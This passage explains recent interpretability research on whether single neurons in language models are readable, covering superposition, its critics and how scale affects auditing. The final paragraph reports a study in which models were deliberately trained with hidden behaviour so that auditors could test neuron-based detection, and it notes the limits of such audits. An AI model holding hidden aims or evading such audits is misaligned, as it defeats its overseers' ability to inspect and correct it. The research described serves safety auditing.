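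The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that branched. That is reasonable here, but a clever enough observer can find a link between almost any two things. If researchers may look for the link after seeing what makes a neuron fire, the claim that neurons have one job becomes as hard to refute as the claim that people always maximise something.

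Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reduce this danger by using descriptions of neurons to make predictions. They studied another Qwen model with these results:

- When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the work therefore seems to happen when neurons fire strongly.
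- An AI judge that had read a neuron's description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, when the alternative was random text.
- Using the descriptions, AI agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The last result is the most impressive because a vague or invented description would be unlikely to produce it. Distinguishing a relevant passage from random text is much easier.

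In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, separated what makes a neuron fire from what it contributes when it does. One neuron in the Llama 3.1 model fires for two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to see what changed. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

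### Which claim the evidence contradicts

"Single neurons mix unrelated concepts" can mean several things, and the new results do not contradict all of them:

| Claim | What the evidence suggests |
| --- | --- |
| A network can store more concepts than it has neurons | Still true of the small networks of 2022 |
| A neuron can fire for unrelated reasons | Still true, as with the two Johns |
| A neuron often contributes unrelated concepts at the same time | False for the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled |
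| Researchers can learn little from single neurons | False for the models in these studies |

The practical claim in the last row, which researchers had commonly joined to the mixed-neuron assumption, fared worst. It followed from superposition only with the auxiliary assumption that the overlaps are arbitrary and frequent enough to make a neuron's activity unreadable. The mixed-neuron assumption survives in a weaker form, since Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are mixed, but it now looks false as a claim about most neurons in the models they studied.

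Critics doubt how far the results reach. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that people can so far explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. He could still be right even if every neuron were readable, because people can understand each neuron without understanding what the neurons do together.

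A model's size can also make its aims harder to test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An auditor of the largest model would therefore have roughly twenty times as many neurons to interpret for each token, however clear each one is.

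The most relevant test for safety is whether neurons help an auditor find something that isn't apparent from a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used models that had been deliberately given hidden behaviour through extra training, so they could check an auditor's answer independently. Neurons helped the auditor find this behaviour, although neurons were usually worse at recognising harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But Shone and Dunlap compared each altered model with the version from before the extra training, and there might be no such clean comparison for an aim that developed gradually during a model's main training. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, that is evidence against a hidden aim only to the extent that the method would have found such an aim.
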